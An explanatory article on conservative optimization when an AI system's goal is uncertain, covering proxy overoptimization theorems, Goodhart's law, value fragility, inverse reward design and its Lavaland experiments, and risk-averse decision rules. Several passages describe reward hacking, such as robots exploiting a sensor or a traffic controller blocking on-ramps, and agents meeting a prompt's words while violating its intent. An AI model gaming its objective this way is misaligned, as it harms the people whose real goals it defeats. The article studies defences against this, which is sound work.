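# Conservative optimization when the intended goal is uncertain

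## How an almost correct objective can lead to an extreme outcome

Conservative optimization is a family of methods for making an automated system behave acceptably when its stated goal may differ from the one its designers intended. A conservative optimizer considers several possible goals and acts more cautiously where they disagree, whereas an ordinary optimizer simply maximizes the stated one. The methods come mostly from research on AI safety, but the same problem arises wherever people use a number as a proxy for what they want, such as test scores for education, step counts for health or citation counts for good research.

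The *true objective* is what the designer wants, which the system cannot observe directly. The *proxy objective* is a stand-in for it that a person wrote or a program learned from data. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, the objective is usually a *reward*, a number attached to each action or outcome. A *policy* is the rule the system uses to choose its actions, and optimizing means searching for the policy that collects the most reward.

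A *near-miss* is a proxy that matches the true objective in most respects but omits something that matters or gives it the wrong weight. Optimizing a near-miss often improves both the proxy score and the true objective at first. In the later stage, called *overoptimization*, the proxy score keeps rising while the true objective falls.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) argued in *Of myths and moonshine* that when a system can affect n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, optimization "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may hate the result.

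Scarcity can push an omitted variable to an extreme. Suppose the objective leaves out a variable that uses up something the other variables need, such as money, time or land. Cutting it a little frees some of that resource for the others, which raises the score slightly. Each further cut does the same, and because the score doesn't include the omitted variable, the optimizer keeps cutting until there is nothing left to cut. A variable that shares no resource with the others is under no such pressure, which is one good reason for the "often" in Russell's claim.

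### The theorem on omitted goods

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) formalizes this intuition. In its model, the state of the world, s, is a list of L attributes. True utility U is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute. A constraint C(s) ≤ 0, where C is also continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute, limits which states are possible. Once a state reaches that limit, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute i also has a minimum value, b_i.

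The robot in the model receives a proxy that depends on only J of the L attributes. It changes the world gradually, stays within the constraint, and eventually raises the proxy to its highest attainable value, or keeps raising it forever if there is no highest value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing else about how the robot does this.

Their first result proves Russell's remark. If the process settles at some state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its minimum there. Suppose one were above its minimum. The robot could lower it by a small amount ε and use the room this leaves under the constraint to raise a proxy attribute by a small amount δ. The new state would be feasible and have a higher proxy score, so the original state could not have been optimal.

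This does not yet establish harm, since the floor might be tolerable. To show harm, the main theorem requires that, for every level of utility u, the set of states that satisfy the constraint and are worth at least u is compact. In ordinary space, this means the set is closed and bounded, so going far enough in any direction makes the state either impossible or worse than u. If this condition holds, then for every incomplete proxy and every u, however low, optimization ends with true utility at or below u, provided the floor of an unmentioned attribute is low enough. Conversely, if the condition fails, there is some incomplete proxy and some route to its maximum along which true utility keeps returning to a decent level.

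Something close to ordinary diminishing returns is enough for compactness. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the utility it adds per unit of constraint it uses up. Compactness holds if sensitivity shrinks towards zero, without ever rising, as the attribute grows, if U and C are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, and if each extra unit of an attribute always uses at least some fixed amount of the constraint. The paper illustrates the result with a content recommender whose designers care about ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. When the proxy is made of any two of these, true utility rises, levels off and then drops.

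Each assumption matters, and dropping one can remove the damage. Sven Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example without compactness. Two goods satisfy x + y ≤ 5, true utility is x + 2y, and the proxy is y alone. Giving up a unit of x adds a unit of y, which is worth twice as much, so maximizing the proxy also maximizes true utility. High minimum values for the attributes also limit the damage. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the robot holds every unmentioned attribute at its starting value, optimizing a proxy that matches U on the remaining attributes yields only gains in U, though they acknowledge that it is hard to build a robot that holds a large and unknown set of attributes fixed.

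### Four goods and a budget of four

A small example shows how much the harm from optimizing a proxy depends on the shape of the true objective. Four goods share a budget of 4 and start with one unit each, at (1, 1, 1, 1). The proxy counts only the first three goods. Optimizing it splits the fourth good's unit equally among them, giving (4/3, 4/3, 4/3, 0).

Suppose true value is the sum of the square roots of the four amounts. The combined contribution of the first three goods rises from 3 to 3.46, and that of the fourth falls from 1 to 0. True value therefore drops from 4 to 3.46, a loss of a little over 13 percent, which is unpleasant but probably survivable.

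Now suppose true value is the sum of the logarithms. The starting point scores 0. The first three goods gain about 0.86 between them, but the logarithm of the fourth falls without limit as its amount approaches zero. The total is −3.75 with a hundredth of a unit left and about −13 with a millionth. As with food or oxygen, no amount of the other goods can make up for having none of the fourth.

An almost correct objective can also include the fourth good but give it the wrong weight. The last column below shows the outcome when the proxy has the right form but gives the fourth good a tenth of its correct weight.

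| True value | Equal split | Fourth good omitted | Fourth good at a tenth of its weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Sum of square roots | 4 | 3.46 | 3.57 |
| Sum of logarithms | 0 | falls without limit | −1.28 |

With square-root utility, it hardly matters whether the designer forgot the fourth good or badly undervalued it. With logarithmic utility, it matters a great deal, because the optimizer keeps about 0.13 units of the undervalued good, which makes the loss finite rather than catastrophic. The theorem covers only omission, but Neth points out that real proxies can also go wrong by using bad weights or by tracking something merely correlated with what people want.

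### Four ways a measure can fail

Economists call a related problem Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. In a 2018 paper that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell cite, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind it.

- *Regressional*: the proxy is the true objective plus noise, so picking the highest score also picks lucky noise.
- *Extremal*: the proxy tracks the true objective over the familiar range and stops tracking it at the extremes.
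- *Causal*: the proxy and the true objective go together, but raising the proxy does not raise the true objective.
- *Adversarial*: other agents, with goals of their own, learn what the proxy rewards and exploit it.

The four-goods case is closest to the extremal kind. Noise can also do serious damage, especially when some estimates are much noisier than others. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an article from a wiki on mathematics and AI alignment, gives an example with ten possible actions. Five are worth $10 each, and the estimates of their worth have a standard deviation of $2. The other five are worth −$20 each, with a standard deviation of $100. Although no estimate is biased, an agent that takes the action with the highest estimate will choose one of the bad five roughly nine times in ten, because the highest estimate is usually one of the noisiest. Adding more options makes this worse.

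The same article includes a counterexample from Garrabrant, in which the true objective and the proxy follow a joint normal distribution with positive correlation. The option with the highest proxy score yields less of the true objective than its score suggested, but it is still the best available choice and probably a very good one. So noise alone may only make the result worse than expected. It does harm when the options with the largest errors are also bad ones, as with the ten actions. According to the article, nobody has yet convincingly written out the exact conditions under which optimizing a proxy backfires.

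### Whether near-misses are usually disastrous

The pessimistic position goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who argued that human value is fragile. In *Value fragility and AI takeover*, Joe Carlsmith (2024) roughly paraphrases this as the claim that a good future does not happen by default, that somebody has to steer towards it using quite specific values, and that getting those values even slightly wrong might lose everything worth having.

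The most general argument for this view is based on extremal Goodhart failure. As Carlsmith describes it, a slightly wrong objective may correlate well with the true one in a small search space, but not in the much larger space that a very powerful optimizer searches. Learning that an outcome scores highest on the wrong objective then gives no information about its true value. The best guess is therefore the value of an outcome picked at random, and most random arrangements of matter are worthless to people.

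The weak step in the argument is the claim of a complete breakdown. In the four-goods example, the outcome that maximizes the proxy is very different from a random one, since it still contains more of three things that people want. This preserves most of the value if each good is valued by the square root of its amount, but none if it is valued by the logarithm, and calling a proxy "slightly wrong" does not distinguish the two cases. Carlsmith thinks that neither this argument nor Russell's remark is enough, as it stands, to show when fragility applies.

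Carlsmith also lists cases where it plainly fails. An agent that wants at least one paperclip would be satisfied with a universe optimized for paperclips. Someone who cares mainly about preventing suffering need not worry much about most random universes, because most of them contain little suffering. Much of the conflict between two agents may disappear if one cares even somewhat about how things go by the other's standards and its other wants do not require endless resources. When Carlsmith tries, hazily, to picture the futures that various other people would consider ideal after reflecting on their values, he would not be surprised if those futures were pretty great by his own standards.

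The choice of example matters a great deal in this dispute. A paperclip maximizer is a poor model of a near-miss, since paperclips are nowhere near human values. Carlsmith suggests imagining an AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has slightly wrong concepts of all three. It is much less clear how hard such a system would have to optimize, and in what circumstances, before it behaved radically differently from a system with the right concepts. He still thinks some degree of extremity is important to the worry, but he leaves open the empirical question of whether powerful systems will optimize that hard.

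Neth argues on mathematical grounds that compactness is both too weak and too strong a condition. It is too weak because the theorem's conclusion follows only if the goods' minimum values are low enough. In Neth's example, two goods satisfy 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, neither can go below zero, true utility is x + y, and the proxy is x. Optimizing the proxy ends near (4.25, 0), where utility is about 4.25. That is a clear loss from a start at (3, 3), where utility is 6, but a small improvement from (2, 2), where it is 4, even though compactness holds in both cases. The condition is too strong because it excludes any utility function with a lower limit, and optimizing a proxy can still make things worse when such a limit exists.

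He proposes two replacements. *Minimal Balance* requires that in every feasible state where true utility is highest, at least one unmentioned good is above its floor, so the proxy's optimum is never the true optimum. *Actual Balance* is stronger. It requires that some unmentioned good is above its floor today, and that every feasible state with that good at its floor is worse than today. Fully optimizing the proxy therefore leaves people worse off than doing nothing.

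In the example of four goods with square roots, the equal split satisfies Actual Balance because it scores 4, while no allocation with none of the fourth good scores above 3.46. If the starting point is instead (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 3.4), which scores about 3.19, Actual Balance fails and optimizing the same defective proxy improves the outcome. An almost correct objective does harm when the starting point already gives the omitted good a reasonable share.

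This explains when proxies fail better than compactness does, and it covers ordinary cases that the original theorem does not. But it gives the pessimist little support, because Actual Balance guarantees a loss without specifying its size. A loss of 13 percent satisfies it as well as ruin does. It also describes only where optimization ends up, not how soon it gets there. The claim that near-misses are *usually* disastrous needs a further premise about how many of the things people care about behave like the logarithm, and neither the theorem nor the philosophy provides one. A designer who cannot tell which kind of good is missing still has a reason for caution, because one of the two possible mistakes is much worse than the other.

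### The parts of a cautious method

Acting on that reason requires three things. One is the *candidate set*, which contains the goals that the system treats as possibly the true one, with or without probabilities attached. In the example of the four goods, the set might contain the two goals "only the first three count" and "all four count". Inverse reward design builds such a set by treating the stated reward as evidence about what the designer meant. This approach does not protect a good that no candidate goal includes.

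The *rule of caution* determines what to do when the candidates disagree. One common rule, called the worst-case rule or maximin, picks the option whose lowest score across the candidates is highest. Other rules subtract a penalty that grows with uncertainty, or require stopping to ask a person.

The *baseline* is the outcome or behaviour from which the method measures gains and losses under each candidate. With the four goods, a natural baseline is the existing equal split. Reducing the fourth good to zero then counts as a loss under the candidate that includes it.

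## Reading a stated objective as evidence: inverse reward design

A designer who writes a reward usually tests it, watches what the system does, and adjusts the numbers until the behaviour looks right. The finished reward is therefore good evidence of what the designer wants in the situations they tested, but much weaker evidence of what they want in others. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) builds a method on this observation. The robot assumes that a fairly competent designer wrote the reward while testing it in a particular environment, and assigns a probability to each true objective that could have led the designer to write it.

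"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who builds a mobile robot to reach a target. She expects it to encounter grass and dirt, so she rewards it for arriving quickly and staying off the grass. Once deployed, the robot encounters lava, which Alice never considered and her reward doesn't penalize. A robot that maximizes her reward as written will drive through the lava whenever that is the shortest route.

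People make allowances for this sort of gap whenever they interpret speech. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red assumes that not all are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose reading a reward the same way, by considering what other rewards the designer could have written and whether they would have made any difference in the environment where she was testing.

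### From the designer's choice to a set of candidates

The method needs a range of rewards the designer could have written, a range of objectives she might have meant, a model of how the robot behaves under any given reward, and a training environment that is complete except for its reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat every reward as a weighted sum of *features*, which are measurable quantities such as the number of steps taken or grass cells crossed. Each list of weights, w, then represents one possible true objective.

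Let f(p) be the average feature totals that the robot collects in the training environment when it optimizes the proxy p. If the true weights are w, the true value of that behaviour is w·f(p), which means multiplying each total by its weight and adding up the results. An ideal designer would pick the proxy that makes this value as high as possible. Real designers make mistakes, so the model gives every proxy some probability, which rises exponentially with the true value of the behaviour it produces:

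P(p | w) = exp(β w·f(p)) / Z(w)

The normalizing constant Z(w) is the sum of exp(β w·f(q)) over every proxy q that the designer could have written. It makes the probabilities add up to one. Bayes' rule then turns the model round:

P(w | p) ∝ P(p | w) × P(w)

Here P(w) is the *prior*, the probability the robot gives to w before it sees the proxy, and P(w | p) is the *posterior*, the probability it gives to w afterwards.

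The weights in p matter only through the behaviour they produced in training, so two proxies with very different weights but the same training behaviour provide the same evidence about w.

The parameter β sets how good the robot assumes the designer is at choosing a proxy. If β is zero, the robot assumes she chose at random, so the posterior equals the prior. As β grows, the robot treats her choice as closer to perfect.

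Dividing by Z(w) also stops the inference from favouring an objective just because it gives high reward to everything, including the proxy's behaviour. A candidate gains probability only if the behaviour Alice chose scores well under it compared with the alternatives available to her. Adding a constant to one of the features everywhere therefore leaves the posterior unchanged, but it can change the result of the worst-case rule, which needs a carefully chosen zero point.

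### The lava case by hand

Suppose Alice's training map has two routes to the target, a six-step dirt route and a four-step route with two steps on grass. Each step has a reward of −1, and Alice's true weight on grass is −3 per cell. For simplicity, suppose she can write only two proxies, one that sends the robot along the dirt and one that sends it across the grass. She writes the first. With β set to 1, the candidates compare as follows.

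| Candidate objective | Value of dirt route | Value of grass route | Probability that Alice writes her proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass −3, lava 0 | −6 | −10 | 0.98 |
| Grass −3, lava −10 | −6 | −10 | 0.98 |
| Grass 0, lava 0 | −6 | −4 | 0.12 |

The robot learns a good deal about grass from the proxy. If it started with even odds between the first and third candidates, the probability of the one that treats grass as harmless falls to 11 percent. With β at 2, that probability falls to under 2 percent.

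The robot learns nothing about lava. Neither route crosses any, so the lava weight is multiplied by zero and the first two candidates explain Alice's choice equally well. Their likelihoods cancel in Bayes' rule, leaving the posterior on the lava weight equal to the prior, so a candidate that began with a probability of 50 percent still has 50 percent.

Now put the robot on a new map, where a four-step route crosses one cell of lava and a detour over dirt takes six steps. If lava is harmless, the short route scores −4 and the detour −6. If lava costs 10, the short route scores −14 and the detour still scores −6. The worst-case rule compares −14 with −6 and picks the detour. (Averaging over the candidates would not reliably do so, because the average is just another single reward function.)

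The robot's caution comes from its prior. If the prior gave lava no chance of being harmful, the robot would drive straight into it, and Alice's proxy would not prevent this. The inference makes the caution selective by removing most of the doubt about grass while leaving the doubt about lava unchanged. A robot that merely distrusted every weight in its reward would have to be as wary of familiar ground as of lava.

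The same zero would instead be strong evidence that lava is harmless if Alice had tested on a map with a four-step shortcut through lava. On that map, a reward with no lava penalty would have sent the robot into the lava while she watched. Repeating the calculation for that shortcut and the six-step dirt route gives her proxy a probability of 0.88 if lava is harmless and about 0.0003 if its true penalty is 10, a ratio of roughly 2,600 to 1. So the robot needs information about where its designer tested the reward, as well as the reward she wrote.

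### Two ways round the normalizing constant

In the hand-worked case, Z(w) had two terms. In general, it has one term for every proxy the designer could have written, and there may be infinitely many. Computing each term requires solving a planning problem to find out how the robot would have behaved under that proxy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore use two approximations.

The first method draws a finite sample of proxies, plans with each in the training environment, and adds up the terms. *Inverse Reward Design* reports that including the candidate w itself in the sum helped.

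The second method borrows from *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a person's objective from demonstrations of good behaviour. It compares the proxy's behaviour with every trajectory possible in the training environment, rather than with the behaviour other proxies would have produced. Z(w) becomes the sum of exp(w·features) over all trajectories, raised to the power β.

This has a simple interpretation. The robot solves the training environment with Alice's proxy and records the feature totals. It then acts as if Alice had given it β demonstrations with those totals, and runs ordinary inverse reinforcement learning on them. The better it assumes she is at designing rewards, the more demonstrations it imagines. In the example with two routes and β at 2, the exact calculation gives the harmless-grass candidate a probability of 1.8 percent, and the imaginary demonstrations give it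 1.5 percent. It makes sense that the two are close, because the model uses the proxy only as evidence of which behaviour is good in training.

Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, avoid the difficulty by having the designer choose from a small set of rewards, which turns Z(w) into a short sum. They also describe a limit that a better approximation would not remove. In their example, Alice is tuning an assistant that buys flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She stops tuning once the assistant picks the $7 nonstop flight in her test set, before she has needed to mention overnight flights. From her reward, a perfect reasoner could infer that the $7 flight was the best one on offer, but not how she would rank the others. A later choice between a cheap overnight flight and a more expensive daytime one depends on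 that ranking, so Mindermann and colleagues went on to ask the designer selected questions.

### Experiments in Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a grid of dirt, grass, lava and target cells in which the robot moves in four directions. The training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass. The test maps were 66.5 percent dirt, 28.5 percent grass and 5 percent lava. They measured the share of runs in which the robot entered a lava cell and compared it with the share for a robot that optimized the proxy literally.

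In the simplest version, the robot had a separate feature for each terrain, including lava, and the training map provided no information about the lava weight. This is the example above, which the researchers describe as a negative side effect.

A second version modelled reward hacking. The robot had two sensors, each with its own indicators for grass, dirt and target. The sensors always agreed in training, so a reward based on either one would have produced the same behaviour there. On the test maps, one sensor registered lava as a target and the other registered it as grass. A robot that takes its reward literally may head for the lava if that reward relies on the first sensor. If the robot instead runs the inference, its candidate rewards include some that rely on each sensor, and the worst-case rule steers it to a target that both sensors detect.

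The inference reduced trips into lava in both versions, and nobody had to tell the robot which of the two kinds of error to expect, which is an advantage. But in both versions the robot had a convenient set of indicators for what matters, which is rarely available in real problems.

The harder versions removed the indicators. Each cell instead produced 50 numbers drawn from a distribution that depended on its terrain, and the designer had no feature for lava. She valued a target cell at +1, dirt at +0.1 and grass at −0.2. The researchers turned these values into a reward in two ways. In one, they used 1,000 examples of the three familiar terrains to fit a linear function from the raw numbers to the values. In the other, they trained a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target, and applied the values to its output.

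The results with raw observations were essentially the same as those with the simple versions. Lava cells differ from familiar ones along some combination of the 50 numbers. Many linear rewards match on the training terrain but differ along that combination, and some of them penalize lava even though no one defined it.

With classifier features, every method did much worse, including the literal one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give two reasons. The classifier must assign each lava cell to one of its three familiar categories, so there is a fair chance that it labels at least one of them a target. The inference is also harder because it plans over terrain that the classifier has transformed non-linearly. It must find a linear reward that reproduces the designer's behaviour while also working out how uncertain that reward is. This result is awkward for the method, because sorting the world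 into familiar categories and then scoring the categories is a natural way to write a reward.

The robot drew a sample of candidate weights from the posterior and could apply the worst-case rule to them in two ways. It could score a whole trajectory under each set of weights and keep the lowest total, or it could take the lowest score at each step and add those up. In a preliminary comparison, the second way was substantially more robust.

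Suppose, for example, that a route crosses one cell of lava and one of ice, both unfamiliar. One sample values lava at −10 and ice at +10, and another reverses these values. Each sample gives the whole route a total of 0, so the route looks acceptable. Taking the minimum at each step instead gives −20. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect that this matters because a limited set of samples represents the posterior poorly. The step-by-step minimum can combine low values from different samples, whereas the whole-route minimum needs a single sample that gives every terrain a low value, which a small set may not contain. The drawback of the step-by-step minimum is that the robot guards against an objective that matches none of its samples.

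These experiments are a proof of concept. The researchers chose the proxy rewards at random in the two simple versions and set the values themselves in the harder ones, rather than asking people to design them. They counted only trips into lava, so a robot that never moved would get a perfect score. They also used the two simple versions to choose the planner before running the main experiment, so the results from those versions may slightly overstate its performance.

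### Several proxies for one objective

A single proxy leaves open whatever its training environment never tested, so an obvious improvement is to collect more of them. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, asked people to write a separate reward for each environment. Usually a designer looks for one reward that works everywhere, and fixing the behaviour on one map often breaks it on another. Ratner and colleagues let her deal with the maps one at a time and treat each reward as a separate observation of the same true objective. They multiply the likelihoods:

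P(w | p₁, …, pₙ) ∝ P(p₁ | w) × … × P(pₙ | w) × P(w)

If Alice had written one reward for a map without lava and another for a map with a shortcut through lava, the first reward would have determined the grass weight and the second would have determined the lava weight.

Unlike the Lavaland experiments, this work used human designers, recruited online. Thirty tuned rewards for a grid world and sixty for a simulated robot arm that had to move around a person and a vase. Working one environment at a time took 51.4 percent less time on average than writing a single reward for all of them, and participants found it much easier. It also gave 69.8 percent less *regret*, the shortfall from the best achievable true reward, in environments the designers had not seen. In the grid world, even a single reward written for all the maps did better when the robot treated it as evidence than when the robot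 took it literally. The main reservation is that Ratner and colleagues showed participants the path the robot should take, whereas real designers have to work out for themselves what good behaviour looks like.

In follow-up experiments with five terrain types in total, designing separately helped most when each map contained three or four of them. It did no better than joint design when each map contained all five, because the designer still had to weigh everything at once. It also did no better when each map contained only two, because the trade-offs were trivial. Designing separately clearly saved time with five maps but not with three, seven or nine.

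Ratner and colleagues also measured how many different rewards would produce the desired path on a given map. People took longer when fewer rewards would work, but the rewards they found worked better on new maps. An environment where almost any sensible reward succeeds is easy to design for, but the robot learns very little from it, as with the lava-free map.

The choice of environment therefore matters, and in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) have the robot choose. After the designer specifies a reward, their method updates the posterior and proposes, from a batch of possible environments, the one expected to reveal the most about the true objective. The designer then revises her reward to suit either all the environments so far or just the new one, and the process repeats.

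He and Dragan tried this on a simulated car that has to merge into the leftmost lane, with a reward made of six features. With simulated designers, the method recovered good rewards faster than choosing environments at random or choosing those with the densest traffic. Some of the most useful environments looked easy, such as one where the current reward led to a crash on a nearly empty road with two other cars. In a study with 14 robotics experts from the researchers' own institution, the method led to the fewest violations, such as collisions and driving off the road, in environments held back for testing.

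Their method lets the designer add a feature that she forgot. For every earlier environment, it calculates the new feature's total for the behaviour that each old proxy produced, then repeats the inference with the longer list of weights. This helps only once somebody has noticed the omission, but proposing awkward environments makes it more likely that somebody will notice before deployment.

Both of these extensions improve the candidate set but plan with the average of the posterior, which leaves out the rule of caution. *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) restores it. Liampas's robot works through batches of environments, some with features it has not encountered before, and carries the posterior from one batch to the next. While it is still learning, it plans with either the lowest sampled reward at each step or the average reward minus a penalty for variance.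 He reports that it adapts quickly to new features, but he tested it only in a 12-by-12 grid world.

Multiplying likelihoods can also fail when two sources contradict each other. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of someone who says she wants avocado toast but nearly always chooses cake. The reward inferred from her words strongly favours toast, and the reward inferred from her habits strongly favours cake. Every candidate reward then makes at least one of the two observations very unlikely, so the product of the likelihoods is tiny for all of them, and rescaling it into a probability distribution may give a meaningless result.

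Krasheninnikov and colleagues prefer to fall back on a broader set of candidate rewards, which they build from behaviour. Their method simulates a batch of trajectories, a random proportion of them from a robot that optimizes the first reward and the rest from one that optimizes the second. It then uses inverse reinforcement learning to find a single reward that explains the whole batch. Repeating this with different proportions gives a range of candidates whose behaviour lies between that of the two original rewards. They prove that acting on any of these candidates yields at least as much true reward as acting on the worse of the two originals.

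How broad the set of candidate rewards should be depends on how much one trusts the sources. In the paper's cooking environment, a robot can turn flour into pasta, or into dough and then into cake or toast, and it cannot undo any of these steps. One source's reward gives 3 for cake, the other's gives 3 for toast, and both give 1 for pasta. The method just described produces only candidates that favor cake or toast, so a robot keeping its options open makes dough. A variant lets each weight come from either source independently, so it includes the possibility that cake and toast are both worth nothing, and the robot leaves the flour alone. This caution is sensible if each source got one weight wrong, but it wastes time if either source was right.

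### When the designer was wrong in training too

All these methods assume that a proxy worked at least fairly well where the designer tested it. This assumption fails in the two-route example if Alice, who still dislikes grass, carelessly writes the proxy that sends the robot across it and never checks. With even prior odds, the robot then becomes 98 percent sure that grass is harmless if β is 1, but only 58 percent sure if β is 0.1. A low β therefore protects against careless designers, but it also makes the robot learn much less from careful ones, and the robot cannot directly tell which kind it has.

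The original model also treats a designer's errors as random, though Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that people may make systematic ones. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) instead explains a bad reward partly by the designer's mistaken beliefs about the agent. The reward would have produced what she expected if the agent had worked as she imagined. The paper's method uses the possible causes of a bad reward to choose questions that would reveal her intention.

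A more recent approach repairs the proxy directly, without inference over candidates. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) point out that the assumption of a nearly optimal proxy does not hold in their test environments. For example, a traffic controller that maximizes average speed can lead cars to block the on-ramps to a motorway.

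The method keeps the designer's proxy reward and adds a learned correction, which starts at zero. In each round, it trains a policy on the corrected reward and collects preferences between that policy's trajectories and those of a reference policy. Where the proxy already matches a preference, the method discourages any change. Where it doesn't, the method mostly lowers the score of the rejected trajectory, on the assumption that harmful proxies tend to score trajectories too high. On a set of reward-hacking benchmarks with simulated preferences, the method reached good behaviour with far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch.

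It does not replace the older method, because it learns from trajectories that somebody has compared. The network still produces some correction for a terrain that appears in none of them, and with a single estimate instead of a set of candidates, the output doesn't show that this correction is a guess. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues made this choice because designers find it hard to supply a prior over rewards, and learned priors can be brittle.

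### Objectives written by and for language models

Language models now write rewards as well as optimize them. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) examines how these rewards go wrong. It describes earlier systems, including Eureka (2024), in which GPT-4 wrote rewards for simulated control tasks and an evolutionary search tested hundreds of them.

A search of this kind matches the designer in inverse reward design more closely than most people do, because it selects rewards by the behaviour they produce in a known environment. It could also record the alternatives it rejected, which would turn Z(w) into a sum over a known list. But its score for comparing rewards is itself a proxy, so the inference would recover the objective behind that score, which may still differ from what the user wanted.

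For a language model, the prompt is often the nearest thing to a stated reward. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) draws this parallel explicitly, treating the user's unstated intent as the true objective and the prompt as a lossy version of it. An agent can satisfy every word of the prompt and still violate the intent, because the prompt leaves out some requirements, constraints the user took for granted, and alternatives she had already rejected without recording why.

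*The Alignment Auditor* (2025), which cites the 2017 paper, proposes a Bayesian framework for verifying and refining the objectives of language models. There seems to be no published version of the original inference for these models, and it would face two obstacles. Each term of Z(w) depends on how the system would have behaved under a different objective, and for a reward used in training, finding out could mean training another model. Trying a different prompt doesn't require that, but a prompt usually comes without a training environment. Alice's robot could discount her silence about lava because it knew that her maps had none. An agent that receives a prompt rarely knows which situations its user had in mind, so it has much less basis for deciding which omissions were deliberate.

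## Why uncertainty alone does not make an optimizer cautious

A robot that treats its stated reward as evidence ends up with a set of candidate goals and a probability for each. If it then averages over the candidates and chooses the plan with the highest expected reward, it behaves exactly as if it were certain of a single goal.

### Averaging many goals into one

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, as in inverse reward design. A plan a produces feature totals f(a), and the candidate w values them at w·f(a). The expected reward of the plan is

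Σ P(w) [w·f(a)] = [Σ P(w) w]·f(a) = w̄·f(a)

where w̄ is the average of the candidate weights. The spread of the candidates has dropped out. Two robots with the same average weights will always choose the same plans, even if one is certain of its goal and the other has almost no idea.

In the earlier example, a robot chooses between a four-step route across one cell of lava and a six-step detour. Suppose it thinks there is a 10 percent chance that lava carries a penalty of 10 and a 90 percent chance that it carries none. The average penalty is 1, so the short route scores −5, the detour scores −6, and the robot drives into the lava. A robot that was certain the penalty was 1 would do the same. A robot that averages penalties this way takes the detour only if it puts the chance of the 10-point penalty above 20 percent.

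*Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, shows that a risk-neutral agent, one that maximizes average utility, may need the whole probability distribution over the state of the world to choose well when it is uncertain about facts. But when only the weights of a linear reward are uncertain, the agent needs only their average.

An agent may gain nothing from knowing that its proxy is wrong. In *All I know is Goodhart*, the alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong writes the true objective as U = V + W, where V is the proxy and W is the unknown error. If every possible error W is as likely as its opposite −W, the errors average to zero, and the agent maximizes V as if it were the true objective.

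An optimizer's caution has to come from something besides uncertainty, usually the shape of its utility function. *Policy Learning with Confidence* (2025) proves this for someone choosing a policy from limited data. Under its conditions, a decision-maker whose utility is linear in the policy's value applies no penalty for uncertainty, but one whose utility is strictly concave, so that each extra unit of value adds less than the last, has to apply one. A convex utility, where each extra unit adds more than the last, makes an agent bolder. *Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization* (2023) uses one deliberately, so that a learning system will try things it knows little about. If the system's estimate of a value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the method scores the option at μ + σ²/(2τ), where τ is a positive constant, so greater uncertainty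 raises the score.

Uncertainty can give a risk-neutral agent a reason to avoid irreversible steps, but only if the agent expects to learn more about its goal. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) studies an agent that has some chance, at every step, of learning its true reward. Until it does, its best policy balances the average reward against its ability to do well later under whichever goal turns out to be right.

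### Rules that respond to the spread

Consider an agent with two candidate goals, one with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. It has three plans. Plan A scores 20 under the likely goal and −50 under the unlikely one. Plan B scores 8 and −2. Plan C is to do nothing, which scores 0 under both.

| Rule | What it computes for each plan | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
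| Expected value | Average score, E[r] | 13 | 7 | 0 | A |
| Maximin | Lowest score | −50 | −2 | 0 | C |
| Minimax regret | Largest shortfall from the best plan (lower is better) | 50 | 12 | 20 | B |
| Conditional value at risk, worst 20% | Average over the worst fifth of the probability | −15 | 3 | 0 | B |
| Variance penalty, k = 0.05 | E[r] − k Var[r] | −9.1 | 6.6 | 0 | B |
| Entropic, β = 10 | −β log E[exp(−r/β)] | −27.1 | 6.4 | 0 | B |

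Maximin does not use the probabilities. An optimizer following it would still choose C if the second goal had a one-in-a-million chance of being right, as long as that goal stayed in the candidate set.

Minimax regret ignores them too, but it counts missed opportunities as well as losses. If the likely goal is right, the best plan scores 20, so B falls 12 short and C falls 20 short. If the unlikely goal is right, doing nothing is best, and B falls only 2 short. The rule therefore chooses B, but each plan's regret depends on which other plans are available. If a fourth plan scores −40 under the likely goal and 25 under the unlikely one, its largest regret is 60, so the rule would not choose it. But including it raises the largest regret of B to 27 and that of C to only 25, so the rule now chooses C.

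*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) uses the probabilities. It is the average score over the worst outcomes that make up a chosen share of the total probability. For plan A, the worst fifth is half −50 and half 20, so the average is −15. A smaller share makes the agent more cautious. In this example, the agent chooses C if the share is under 12.5 percent, B if it is between 12.5 and 50 percent, and A if it is larger.

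An older measure, *value at risk*, uses only the score at the edge of the tail. With a 15 percent tail, plan A gets the full 20 points, because its 10 percent chance of disaster lies entirely beyond that edge.

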